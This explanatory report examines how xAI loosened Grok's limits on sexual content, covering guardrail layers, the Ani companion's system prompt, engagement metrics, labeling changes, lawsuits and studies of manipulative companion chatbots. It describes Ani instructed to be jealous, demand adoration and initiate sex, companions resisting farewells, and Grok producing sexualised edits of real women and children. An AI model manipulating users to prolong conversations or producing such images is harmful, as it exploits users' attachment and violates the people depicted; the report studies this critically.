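# Why Elon Musk's xAI loosened Grok's limits on sexual content

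## What are Grok, xAI and X, and what did the Washington Post report?

Grok is a chatbot and image generator from xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk founded in 2023. Since March 2025, xAI has also owned X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Around the start of 2026, X users had Grok edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis, transparent clothing or sexual poses, and the results appeared publicly on the network. On February 2, 2026, Faiz Siddiqui, Nitasha Tiku and Elizabeth Dwoskin reported for The Washington Post, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users, but led to Grok generated sexualised images*, that the episode stemmed from decisions inside the company. They wrote that xAI, under pressure from Musk to make Grok more popular, had spent 2025 loosening its limits on sexual content and had ignored staff who warned of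 the legal and ethical risks.

### Grok and how xAI sold it

Grok has its own website and phone apps, and it runs in Tesla cars. It is also part of X, where it has a public account. X users can ask the account a question or ask it to alter a picture, and Grok replies in public, according to a New York Times article included in a House hearing record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Most image generators give the picture only to the person who asked for it, who then decides whether to share it.

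xAI added images to Grok in stages. Grok could generate pictures from August 2024 and edit a photograph that a user uploaded from March 2025. Later in 2025 came Grok Imagine, a tool for making and editing images and video, and Fortune (2026) traced the January images back to its launch. Grok Imagine has a "spicy" mode, which xAI marketed for sexually suggestive or nude output. In July 2025 xAI also introduced companions, animated characters with fixed personalities for continuing personal conversation. The best known is Ani, a young woman drawn in the style of Japanese animation.

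xAI used the word "spicy" to promote Grok before it released the image tools. Its *Announcing Grok* (2023), dated November 3, advertised a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems." Fortune (2023) took the line as a dig at competitors, and TheWrap's *Elon Musk Launches X's AI Tool Grok, a 'Rebellious' Rival to ChatGPT* presented Grok as less likely than its rivals to say that it could not answer. Musk added on X that Grok was "based," slang that roughly praises someone for not caring what others think and that PYMNTS's *Musk Unveils 'Spicy' and 'Rebellious' AI Chatbot Grok* explained to its readers. He had already promised a "maximally truth-seeking" system, in contrast to what he called the "woke" products of other companies.

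None of this early marketing was about sex, and in 2023 Grok handled only text, though xAI hoped to add the ability to process images and audio. xAI also said it wanted to empower users "subject to the law," and it promised to work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse. The marketing is good evidence that xAI wanted Grok to refuse fewer requests than its rivals from the beginning, but it gives little reason to think anyone there was planning sexual companions or an undressing tool.

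### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail is any measure that stops a model from producing certain content. A company can add guardrails at several points between the raw model and the finished post, and can remove one without removing the others. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, went through most of these points to rebut the idea that Grok is a neutral tool and that only its users are to blame.

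The earliest is training, when a developer can keep certain examples out of the data a model learns from. OpenAI used image recognition to remove pornography from the data behind its image generator DALL-E. Developers also employ people to label and correct a model's outputs, and a model rated well for declining a request tends to decline similar ones later. At xAI these workers are called "AI tutors," and the human data team oversees them. Grok's behavior therefore depends partly on what the tutors may look at and what they mark as acceptable.

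The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user types anything. It is easy to write and quick to change, and a small edit can have large effects. For a short time in 2025, Grok inserted warnings about "white genocide" into answers on almost any subject, and xAI blamed an employee who had tampered with the system prompt. Salvaggio also points to a line in Grok's published instructions saying that the words "teenage" and "girl" in an image request do not necessarily mean that the person is underage. Salvaggio suspects that this line made the model more likely to accept such requests, which is plausible, but the essay does not test it. System prompts are a weak barrier in any case, because users often find wordings that get around them.

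An input filter checks a request before the model acts on it, and may block or silently rewrite it. An output filter checks the finished picture, usually with image-recognition software, before anyone sees it. Grok already had a detector of this kind, which marked some images as not safe for work and hid them behind a click. As Salvaggio observes, the same detector could have kept those images off X entirely, so labeling them instead was a publishing decision and had little to do with technical limits.

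The remaining guardrails are in the design of the product. A company decides who may use an image tool, whether it accepts photographs of real people, whether it charges money, and whether results go straight to a public feed. These choices don't change the model, but they can greatly change how many people are harmed. A model that will digitally undress people on request does less damage in a closed test than behind a button on a large social network.

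### NCII and CSAM

Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means real or AI-made sexual images of a person who did not agree to them. The Take It Down Act, which the US Congress passed in April 2025, deals with the publication of such images, both real and computer-generated, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*. Many of the pictures that Grok made in January 2026 showed women in tiny bikinis, not naked, and laws differ on whether such pictures count as "intimate." Canadian legislators amended a criminal bill in April 2026 so that it would cover nearly nude images as well as AI-made ones.

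CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. Its definition does not depend on consent, because a child cannot give it. In many jurisdictions, AI-made images count as CSAM. An edited photograph of a real child can be both NCII and CSAM. Platforms have typically found CSAM by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images. Siddiqui and colleagues describe this method as ill suited to Grok, because a picture the model has just made is not in any database. It is also unsettled how existing laws apply to an AI company, a question that the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks, quoted by Salvaggio, called "pretty murky."

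### The companies

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. He founded xAI as a separate company in March 2023 and announced it that July. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, gives March 28, 2025 as the effective date of xAI's acquisition of X. The merged company both made the image generator and ran the network where its images spread. X employees who worried about Grok were now raising their concerns with colleagues in the same group.

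SpaceX, which Musk also runs, acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that xAI accounted for $250 billion of the combined company's value. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) noted that the deal put Grok, X and the satellite internet service Starlink in one company. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each merger. He also kept control when SpaceX went public on June 12, 2026. According to the prospectus SpaceX filed nine days earlier, he was expected to hold about 82 percent of the votes after the offering.

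The company's name has changed twice since then. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI as Trump pushes to use* (2026). On October 4, an X user asked Musk whether the unit might become SpaceXSI, and he said it would. Reuters' *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026) linked the decision to President Donald Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The company's X account took the new name on October 10, and by late October the company's legal terms named SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. Everything the Post described happened under the original name, xAI, which is still the clearest name for the company.

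### What the Post reported

The article appeared on the day that SpaceX bought xAI. It mainly claims that xAI embraced sexual material as part of a drive for popularity that came from Musk. Siddiqui and colleagues relied on internal documents, more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, and people familiar with Musk's thinking, some of them anonymous. According to these sources, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices after he left his government post in May 2025, and in meeting after meeting he championed "user active seconds," a measure of how long people spend conversing with Grok.

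xAI released Ani and other companions with instructions to hold users' attention, in Ani's case partly through jealousy and sexual talk. The company had at first advised several teams to skip sexual material during training so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025, it had dropped that advice and asked members of the human data team to sign a waiver accepting exposure to such content. In December 2025, it built Grok's image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them.

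Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that these tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities and might break the law. xAI's own AI safety team consisted of two or three people for most of the year. Musk and xAI did not respond to the reporters' detailed request for comment, and X did not respond to a separate request. The article presents their side only through public remarks from January, including Musk's statement that he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok.

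Some retellings of the Post's article changed its claim. The Post's sources talked about Grok's popularity, but Knobloch, in *Media report* on the German technology site heise, and the Basque news site Orain (2026) wrote that the aim was to make X more attractive. Dodds wrote in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, for The Independent, that Musk reportedly told engineers to lean into sexual features, but the Post's article mentions no such order.

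### Timeline

- March 28, 2025: xAI acquires X.
- Spring 2025: xAI sends the human data team its waiver on sexual and other disturbing content. In May, Musk leaves his government post, and the first cases surface of users undressing women with Grok.
- June 2025: A post on X about Grok's edits of women's photographs draws more than 27 million views.
- July 2025: xAI releases its companions, including Ani.
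- December 2025: Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior announce that they are leaving. xAI builds image editing into X. On December 31 Musk posts a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests for such edits surge.
- January 9, 2026: xAI restricts image generation in Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers. The separate app and website stay open to everyone.
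- January 10–16, 2026: Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines block Grok, all of them temporarily. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general open investigations. X announces limits on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sues xAI over images of her.
- Late January 2026: The European Commission opens an investigation of X, days after the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days.
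- February 2–3, 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI, and the Post publishes its article. The next day French authorities search X's offices in Paris.
- March 16, 2026: Three teenagers from Tennessee sue xAI over sexual images that a user had made from pictures of them.
- April 2026: SpaceX tells investors that inquiries into Grok's images could cost it access to some markets, as reported in The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).
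- May 2026: SpaceX's first public share-sale filing lists Grok's spicy mode among the company's risks, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).
- June 2026: Canada's privacy commissioner finds that Grok's image generation broke the country's privacy law. SpaceX goes public.
- July and October 2026: xAI becomes SpaceXAI, then SpaceXSI.
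- November 23, 2026: The attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sue Musk's companies. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, reports their argument that the businesses harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed Grok. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) adds the accusation that the companies promoted both X and Grok as safe.

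## How did xAI try to keep people talking to Grok?

Through most of 2025, Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT on Apple's chart of free iPhone apps, and it reached the top ten only in January 2026. Siddiqui and colleagues say the ranking bothered Musk, who accused large companies of colluding against Grok. In *Grok has 64 million monthly users*, a summary of New York Times reporting, Molla writes that by September Musk was suing Apple and OpenAI over Grok's position in the store. Molla put Grok at 64 million users a month and ChatGPT at about 700 million a week. Because a monthly count includes people who used Grok only once that month, the real gap was wider than those figures suggest.

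Musk responded by spending his time at xAI. He had been visibly present there since early spring, and after leaving government he sometimes slept at the offices. xAI advised some employees not to take vacations in late spring or early summer, and staff regularly worked nights and weekends. Besides sexual content, Musk's ideas for growth included making Grok "edgier," according to The Decoder's *Musk's xAI reports 64 million monthly Grok users, far behind ChatGPT*, and Grok began producing antisemitic and racist answers. Several senior researchers left, and Musk tightened his control and fired managers.

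### A measure that counts time

Before Musk championed "user active seconds" at xAI, he had used a similar measure at X. Robison (2024), in *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter*, reported that in January 2024 Musk announced a seven-day average of 360.7 billion "user seconds" at X and called the measure the "hardest to game." A source at X told Robison that a bot counts as a daily or monthly user as long as it stays logged in, whereas counting seconds excludes bots. Robison was unconvinced, because no competitor used the figure and so nobody could compare X with Instagram or TikTok. Seconds per person will also rise if a network loses casual users and keeps its devoted ones, even though the network is shrinking.

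Theaspect of chatbot use that a company measures affects which conversations look valuable. Suppose one person asks Grok to convert a recipe to metric units and leaves after 40 seconds, while another chats with a companion for 25 minutes. Measured in user active seconds, the companion chat counts 37.5 times as much as the recipe request. A count of active users would include each person once, and a count of subscriptions would depend only on who pays. In a count of completed tasks, the recipe request would score one and the companion chat would probably score zero. If engineers improved Grok so that the recipe visit took only 20 seconds, its score in user active seconds would fall by half.

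Someone who spends 25 minutes fixing a computer program with Grok may find the long session useful. But the measure counts that time the same as time from a person who has spent the last ten minutes trying to leave. Siddiqui and colleagues do not explain how xAI counted pauses, or whether Musk watched a total or an average per user.

The time users spend with Grok is also only loosely related to xAI's income. Under a flat subscription, a longer chat uses more computing and brings in nothing extra unless it persuades the user to subscribe or renew. SpaceX later used more conventional measures to describe Grok to investors. Chowdhry reports in *SpaceX* that the company's filing gave about 117 million monthly Grok users in March 2026 and about 1.9 million paying users.

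The instructions xAI wrote for its companions became public. They are better evidence of how xAI designed the companions than Musk's fondness for a metric, which does not prove that anyone built a product to satisfy it.

### Ani and the other companions

xAI was working on its avatars before Musk left government. At a staff meeting in April 2025, a company lawyer told AI tutors that xAI wanted data on their faces and voices to make the avatars seem more human, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data*. A note a week later called supplying such data a job requirement. The Journal also reported that Musk directly oversaw Ani's development, and that some tutors who had contributed disliked how sexualized the character turned out. xAI's response was "Legacy Media Lies." The April meeting suggests that the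 push for engagement in the summer did not start the avatar project, though it may have shaped what the avatars became.

Musk announced the companions on July 14, 2025, as a feature for subscribers to SuperGrok, the paid version, and spent the day encouraging people on X to try them, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Turns His AI Into a Flirty Anime Girlfriend*. The first two were Ani and a crass red panda called Bad Rudi. xAI later added Valentine, a male character with shaggy hair and a vaguely British accent. Conger, in *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, for The New York Times, found that both he and Ani flirted with users of any gender and that Ani tended to turn to sex sooner. Musk shared a clip of Ani dancing in underwear. At the time, Meta and OpenAI were avoiding sexual chatbots because of the reputational and regulatory risks. Smaller companies that allowed intimate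 talk usually let users design their own characters, whereas xAI wrote Ani's personality itself.

That personality became public because Grok's website exposed the system prompts behind its characters, as 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained and verified code from the site. A longer copy, posted online as *xAI Ani System Prompt*, includes the lines they published. In it, xAI has the model play a girlfriend in a codependent relationship who expects the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION." She is possessive and "EXTREMELY JEALOUS," and shouts expletives when she feels that way. She is also always somewhat aroused and willing to "go full Literotica," referring to a website for erotic stories.

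Jealousy can lengthen a chat. When a user mentions a spouse or a friend, the chatbot gives an emotional reply, and reassuring it takes more messages. Conger interviewed a man named Carlos who had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day. He came to regret the sexual conversations, told Ani he was married and asked to keep things platonic. The chatbot swore at him and acted jealous, so he tried to reason with it. The argument added to user active seconds just as any other conversation would. Carlos eventually deleted his chat history.

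The demand for adoration works through obligation, since leaving a character that seems to need attention can feel like neglect. Making Ani a girlfriend also removes the usual stopping point, because there is no task to finish. A conversation with an assistant ends when the user has the answer, and in the longer copy xAI specifically has Ani avoid behaving like an assistant.

Ani could bring up sex before the user did, so the user didn't have to steer the conversation there. When the companions came out, MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quoted the instruction to "be explicit and initiate." The longer copy of the instructions also discourages Ani from asking whether the user is comfortable with a topic, on the grounds that this feels unnatural. Such a question would have given a hesitant user an easy chance to stop.

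xAI instructed another companion to add a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. Ani's prompt had a cruder version of this. If the user typed only an ellipsis, the model was to carry on from its previous reply, which let people extend a scene without thinking of anything to say. xAI also used the technique outside romance, in the prompt for a conspiracy theorist persona, where 404 Media found an instruction to keep the human engaged with follow-up questions.

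The line about stalled chats would make little sense as character description alone, and neither would an instruction for another companion to create a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now." Both concern how long people stay and whether they want to continue. Other parts of Ani's prompt may have a more innocent explanation. The jealous girlfriend is a stock character in Japanese animation, and whoever wrote Ani may have wanted a vivid personality more than a long conversation. Ani is also told to keep many replies short, avoid monologues and turn cold toward rude users, which has little to do with retention.

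### Levels, streaks and notifications

xAI also attached rewards to conversation. Conger, drawing partly on online guides, reported that users earned points for long conversations, for sharing their hopes and dreams, and for remembering earlier topics. As they moved up through levels, they unlocked more sexual content, including the ability to strip Ani down to lingerie. Euronews (2025) described an "affection system" in which the user's choices affected whether Ani blushed or sent a heart. That description came from Grok, and chatbots can be wrong about their own features, but it is consistent with what users and testers found.

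The levels made users spend time talking before they could see sexual content, even if they only wanted to see the lingerie. Grok's companions also had streaks, which unlocked clothing for continued regular use and so discouraged breaks. Push notifications invited users to resume conversations, some of them sexual, and could reach users when the app was closed, which a system prompt can't do. Levels mainly lengthened each visit, while streaks and notifications led to more visits, and both effects added to the total time.

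xAI did not invent these features. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script from signing up to canceling a subscription and recorded the screen. Two researchers then independently marked each recording of the later stages. They were looking for "dark patterns," meaning interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. They found many in all five apps, and levels and erotica were common too. What set xAI apart was that it put a companion of this kind inside a general-purpose chatbot with tens of millions of users, many of whom had come for something else.

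### Common Sense Media's tests

Some of those users were teenagers. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general urged xAI, Meta and ten other companies to do more to protect children from AI-generated erotic content. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, began testing Grok that November. Its report on the tests, *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), rated Grok's overall risk as "unacceptable," and the group advised parents not to let teenagers use it.

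The testers set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and tried the iPhone app, the website and Grok's account on X. They used free and paid plans, with the app's Kids Mode on and off. In the app, they gave the user's true age on some accounts and a false age on others. They avoided sophisticated ways around the guardrails, since few teenagers would know them. They finished on January 22, 2026, and the findings cover Grok's behavior up to January 16.

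Grok's website did not ask users their age, so teenagers could reach the adult companions. The app asked, but accepted whatever age the user entered. Grok did not apply stricter limits when users mentioned parents, classes or being underage. It occasionally asked whether a user was 18, but a yes was enough. xAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required a parent's permission for users under 18.

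Teenagers who gave their real age could talk to only one companion, Good Rudi, a milder version of the red panda. But its safeguards for teenagers weakened as conversations got longer, and xAI had given its companions several ways to keep a conversation going. In long conversations, Good Rudi began answering in the voices of the adult companions and produced explicit sexual content. The testers got it to engage in erotic roleplay even in Kids Mode.

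The companions also acted possessively and compared themselves with the user's real friends. When a tester asked one to talk all night, it agreed immediately. When testers described troubling feelings, companions stressed that they were there for the user and did not suggest contacting a parent, a counselor or a crisis line.

Common Sense Media concluded that xAI designed these features to create dependency, but its tests show only that the features existed and that the guardrails could fail. The group did not publish failure rates, and because it used test accounts, it could not measure whether any real teenager became dependent. Evidence on dependency comes from studies of people who use AI companions.

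### Do these designs hold people, and do they harm them?

Researchers have better evidence that such tactics keep people talking than that they do lasting damage. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps, not including Grok, with another AI model playing the user. None of the replies from Flourish, a wellness app, used manipulation to keep the user from leaving. In the other five apps, 37.4 percent of replies did, for example by implying that the user was leaving too early or that the chatbot would suffer.

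The researchers then tested such replies in an experiment in which 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

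| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed afterward | Average messages sent afterward | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
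| Grabbing the user's arm, in roleplay | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The hint had the largest effect, about one standard deviation for time (d = 1.02) and more for messages (d = 1.31). For the needy plea, the effects were 0.38 and 0.43. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five replies. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a sample of the conversations that continued, about three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

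All of that extra time would have counted as a gain in user active seconds, even though people weren't enjoying themselves more and most were still trying to leave. The results also suggest that Ani's jealousy wasn't an especially good way to keep customers. The closest equivalent, the needy plea, kept people for less than half a minute longer and made them much more inclined to quit. A tempting question or an unfinished story kept them far longer, without measurably hurting the company's reputation. xAI's line about reviving a stalled chat is closer to that approach. But the effects are small in absolute terms. Even the best tactic added only about 80 seconds, and the participants had met the chatbot only that day. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, but neither is comparable to months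 with Ani.

Longer trials give a more mixed picture. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. The trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the claim that companions are addictive by nature. But the trial compared having a companion with not having one, so it did not isolate the effect of designing a companion to work harder at keeping users.

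Hale and Summerfield (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to that. In randomized trials with 3,534 people, they changed a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. They distinguished between liking, which is how pleasant people find a conversation, and wanting, which is the urge to continue or return to it. Dependence can develop when wanting persists without liking. Over four weeks with relationship-seeking AI, participants began to show this pattern, with no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, which is another reason to doubt that Ani's all-capitals jealousy was effective. The study is the strongest evidence so far that a companion's design can make people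 want to keep talking to it without enjoying it, though a lack of benefit is not the same as harm.

Other experiments suggest that the effects depend on the person. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarizes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which found that the type of conversation and whether people used text or voice influenced emotional dependence and problematic use. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, became more dependent. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a randomized experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which an AI companion took time and energy away from some groups' human relationships.

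Averages can easily hide a problem that affects only a few heavy users. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20.2 percent of respondents had tried an AI companion. Of those, 31.1 percent had done so only once or twice and 7.6 percent used one daily. Daily users were about 1.5 percent of the whole sample, so a trial that recruits ordinary adults will include few of them.

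Chen and Hiniker sought out more committed users, interviewing 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were about 18 to 25 years old. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. One, a 19-year-old man, had used Grok. He told his companion that he felt down, talked it through and said he felt better. The conversation could have ended there, but the chatbot asked more questions about his feelings and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. Users of other apps described jealous outbursts, sexual advances that continued after they objected and, in one case, a threat of suicide when the user tried to break up. Interviews with 16 volunteers cannot show how common such behavior is, but the accounts closely match the behavior that xAI wrote into Ani's instructions, and they show what it can be like for someone who is attached to the character.

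### The case for letting adults choose

Some users are glad to have companions. Vivian, whom Conger interviewed, talked with Valentine every day, sometimes for hours, and said she had become happier and more creative and had started writing poetry again. Despite their findings about goodbyes, De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research showing that companions can relieve loneliness. Alex Cardinell, the founder of Nomi AI, told Conger that many of his customers are divorced or widowed, and that a chatbot can be a safer way to explore desire than meeting someone in person. Musk predicted that the companions would raise the birth rate, but Conger reports no evidence for this.

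There is a good argument for letting adults have sexual conversations with Grok's companions, and it is stronger than the argument for allowing sexual content in Grok's image tools. Ani is fictional, and a sexual conversation with her does not require a photograph of anyone. It is hard to say why a company should refuse an adult who wants to spend an evening that way, or why the time is worse spent than on a video game that also has levels and streaks. Disapproval of sexual content alone does not show that xAI was wrong to offer it.

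But Cardinell's defense depends on the user being able to leave. A person can withdraw consent, he said, "by just closing the app." De Freitas and colleagues found that people do not always leave, even when they have used a chatbot for only 15 minutes, and that many of their participants stayed to be polite. xAI wrote a character who objects to rivals and demands devotion, then added notifications for people who had closed the app. Some adults may want such a partner, and on Nomi they could have designed one. But Carlos got Ani's jealousy by default and discovered it when he asked her to stop.

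## How did xAI change its use of sexual material in training?

A company can use a system prompt to make a model play a jealous girlfriend, but how well the model plays her depends on its training. In 2025 xAI changed its rules on what material the people who trained Grok could work with. They had previously skipped sexual material, but it became a routine part of their job.

### How a label changes a model

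A model like Grok first learns from a huge collection of text, pictures or sound. When xAI announced its image generator Aurora in December 2024, it wrote that it had trained the model on billions of examples from the internet. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed for the three Tennessee teenagers suing xAI, quotes that announcement. After this stage, a model can imitate much of what the collection contained, including things the company doesn't want it to imitate, and people then have to steer its behavior.

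AI tutors at xAI help shape Grok's behavior by reviewing individual items. An item may be a request with two possible replies from Grok, a generated picture or a recording of someone talking. The tutor rates it, picks the better reply, corrects it, transcribes it or skips it. Engineers use these judgments to adjust the model so that it is more likely to produce outputs resembling the approved ones.

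Tutors can't rate every reply, so AI companies commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices by scoring each reply. If reply A scores r_A and reply B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a tutor would prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The chance is 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 88 percent when A leads by two points. Engineers then have the chatbot answer many new requests and train it to produce replies that score highly. A tutor's opinion of one erotic story can therefore affect how the chatbot writes others that no tutor reads.

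An item that the tutor skips has no such effect. If tutors always skip erotic scenes, nobody corrects the model when it writes clumsy dialogue or draws a body with three arms, and the reward model has no examples of good scenes. The model stays poor at sexual material even as it improves at other things. Skipping also doesn't teach the model to refuse, because a tutor has to look at a sexual request and rate a refusal above an answer to do that. A model that was originally trained on pornography may therefore still produce some on request, though not very well.

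Labeling usually makes a model better at producing what tutors approve, but the effect depends on the kind of label. If a tutor compares two generated nudes and chooses the more realistic one, training on that choice makes the model better at generating nudes. If the tutor instead marks the same two pictures as forbidden, engineers can use them to teach the model to refuse, or to train a classifier, software that sorts content into categories and can block the forbidden ones.

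Once a company permits nudes, its tutors also face a harder judgment. Without a rule to skip nudity, they have to decide whether a naked person looks like an adult, and a person in a generated image has no birth date to check. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, said more generally in Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* (2025) that a company that draws no hard line will face more gray areas.

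The teenagers' lawyers go further and argue that nobody can stop a model that makes sexual images of adults from making CSAM, because it has also learned what children look like and can combine the two. The danger is serious, but the claim that it "cannot be prevented" is true at most of the model by itself, since an output filter may still catch the finished picture. The filter then has to stop everything that the model would have been bad at making if it hadn't been trained on sexual material. A change in labeling rules can therefore weaken a guardrail even if the company leaves every filter in place.

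### From skipping to labeling

xAI began cautiously. Its original advice to skip sexual material, which three people described to Siddiqui and colleagues, covered other sensitive content too. The company was not avoiding sex altogether. Its voice feature for Grok 3, a model it announced in February 2025, offered premium subscribers explicit sexual content, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition*.

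xAI issued the waiver that spring, weeks before Musk officially left his government post. The company asked members of the human data team to pledge to work with profane content, including sexual material. It warned them of exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content" that might traumatize them or cause psychological stress. Two former employees confirmed receiving the waiver and the Post obtained a copy, which makes it the best documented of the changes. The waiver alarmed some of the team, who had joined a company that described its purpose as accelerating scientific discovery. They wondered whether xAI was willing to produce any content that would attract and keep users.

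Soon after Musk's return to xAI, human resources sent a note telling the team, which then oversaw hundreds of tutors, to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable working with explicit material. This suggests that xAI expected new hires to handle it.

By the summer xAI had changed the advice, according to two people. A worker on Grok's image generator recalled getting permission to label AI-generated nudes. Siddiqui and colleagues do not say who made the decision, and it is unclear from the permission alone what the labels were for.

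The same worker had often seen requests to "undress" people since the spring, and estimated that Grok fulfilled about 90 percent of them. If the rate was anywhere near that high in the spring, Grok could already make many of these pictures when xAI changed the rule. More labeling can't have created that ability, though it may have improved the pictures or made Grok more likely to produce them.

Some of the lawsuits focus more on the original training data. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* covers one in which the plaintiff alleges that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not filter sexual and abusive content out of that data, and that Grok could not have generated the deepfakes if xAI had done so. The second claim is doubtful for many of the January images, because a model can learn what a bikini looks like from ordinary beach photographs,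 which a pornography filter would leave in.

### What the tutors saw and heard

Much of the new material was audio. A manager said that in the months after the waiver, the team kept encountering sexually charged recordings, including lewd conversations that people in Teslas had with the car's chatbot and other users' sexual exchanges with Grok. Another employee, who worked on audio recognition, told Siddiqui and colleagues that the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence.

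An audio recognition system trained on little sexual vocabulary will tend to transcribe it incorrectly. Training on explicit recordings makes Grok better at following sexual conversations, which it must do to reply sensibly. It would also help a filter detect such conversations. However, the manager said the recordings surfaced while the team was training Grok to engage in them.

Business Insider had described similar work in September 2025, more than four months before the Post's article. Its reporters interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). Twelve said they had encountered sexually explicit material, including requests for CSAM, though not all twelve had necessarily seen CSAM or a request for it. Staff said they had to review hundreds of explicit images, videos and audio files.

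Some of the audio came from Project Rabbit, which xAI set up to improve Grok's conversation. Workers transcribed users' chats, many of them explicit. xAI later split the project in two, keeping the name Rabbit for adult themes and using "Fluffy" for teaching Grok to talk with children. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’* reports that workers also had to read semi-pornographic scripts. One former employee called the work "basically audio porn."

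The workers also saw explicit stories and images involving minors. Users had asked for some of this material, and on rare occasions Grok had generated it. Storyboard18 reported that xAI told workers to flag and isolate such outputs so that they would not influence later training. xAI thus treated sexual content involving minors differently from adult sexual content, which by then it let at least some tutors label.

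### Did CSAM get into the training data?

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, took Business Insider's report to mean that xAI was training its model on users' requests for CSAM. The instruction to isolate the material suggests otherwise. But it is a weak safeguard, because tutors can isolate only what they see and recognize, and a model produces far more than they can check.

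In a lawsuit filed on August 26, 2026, a survivor of childhood abuse suing as Jane Doe alleges that xAI used images of that abuse to build Grok's image and video tools, and that Grok then generated new sexual images of her. According to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026), her lawyers argue that xAI's terms make public X posts and Grok's own outputs training data by default. An illegal picture made by Grok could then help train Grok's next version. Deleting the picture afterward would not remove its influence, because engineers have no easy way to undo the effect of one example on a trained model.

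CSAM could plausibly have entered Grok this way, but terms that permit a use do not prove that xAI used any particular image that way. Ars Technica noted that the suit was the first to accuse xAI of training on CSAM and that the complaint did not go into great detail about it. For now, the allegation is much less well supported than the change in labeling rules, which several former workers described.

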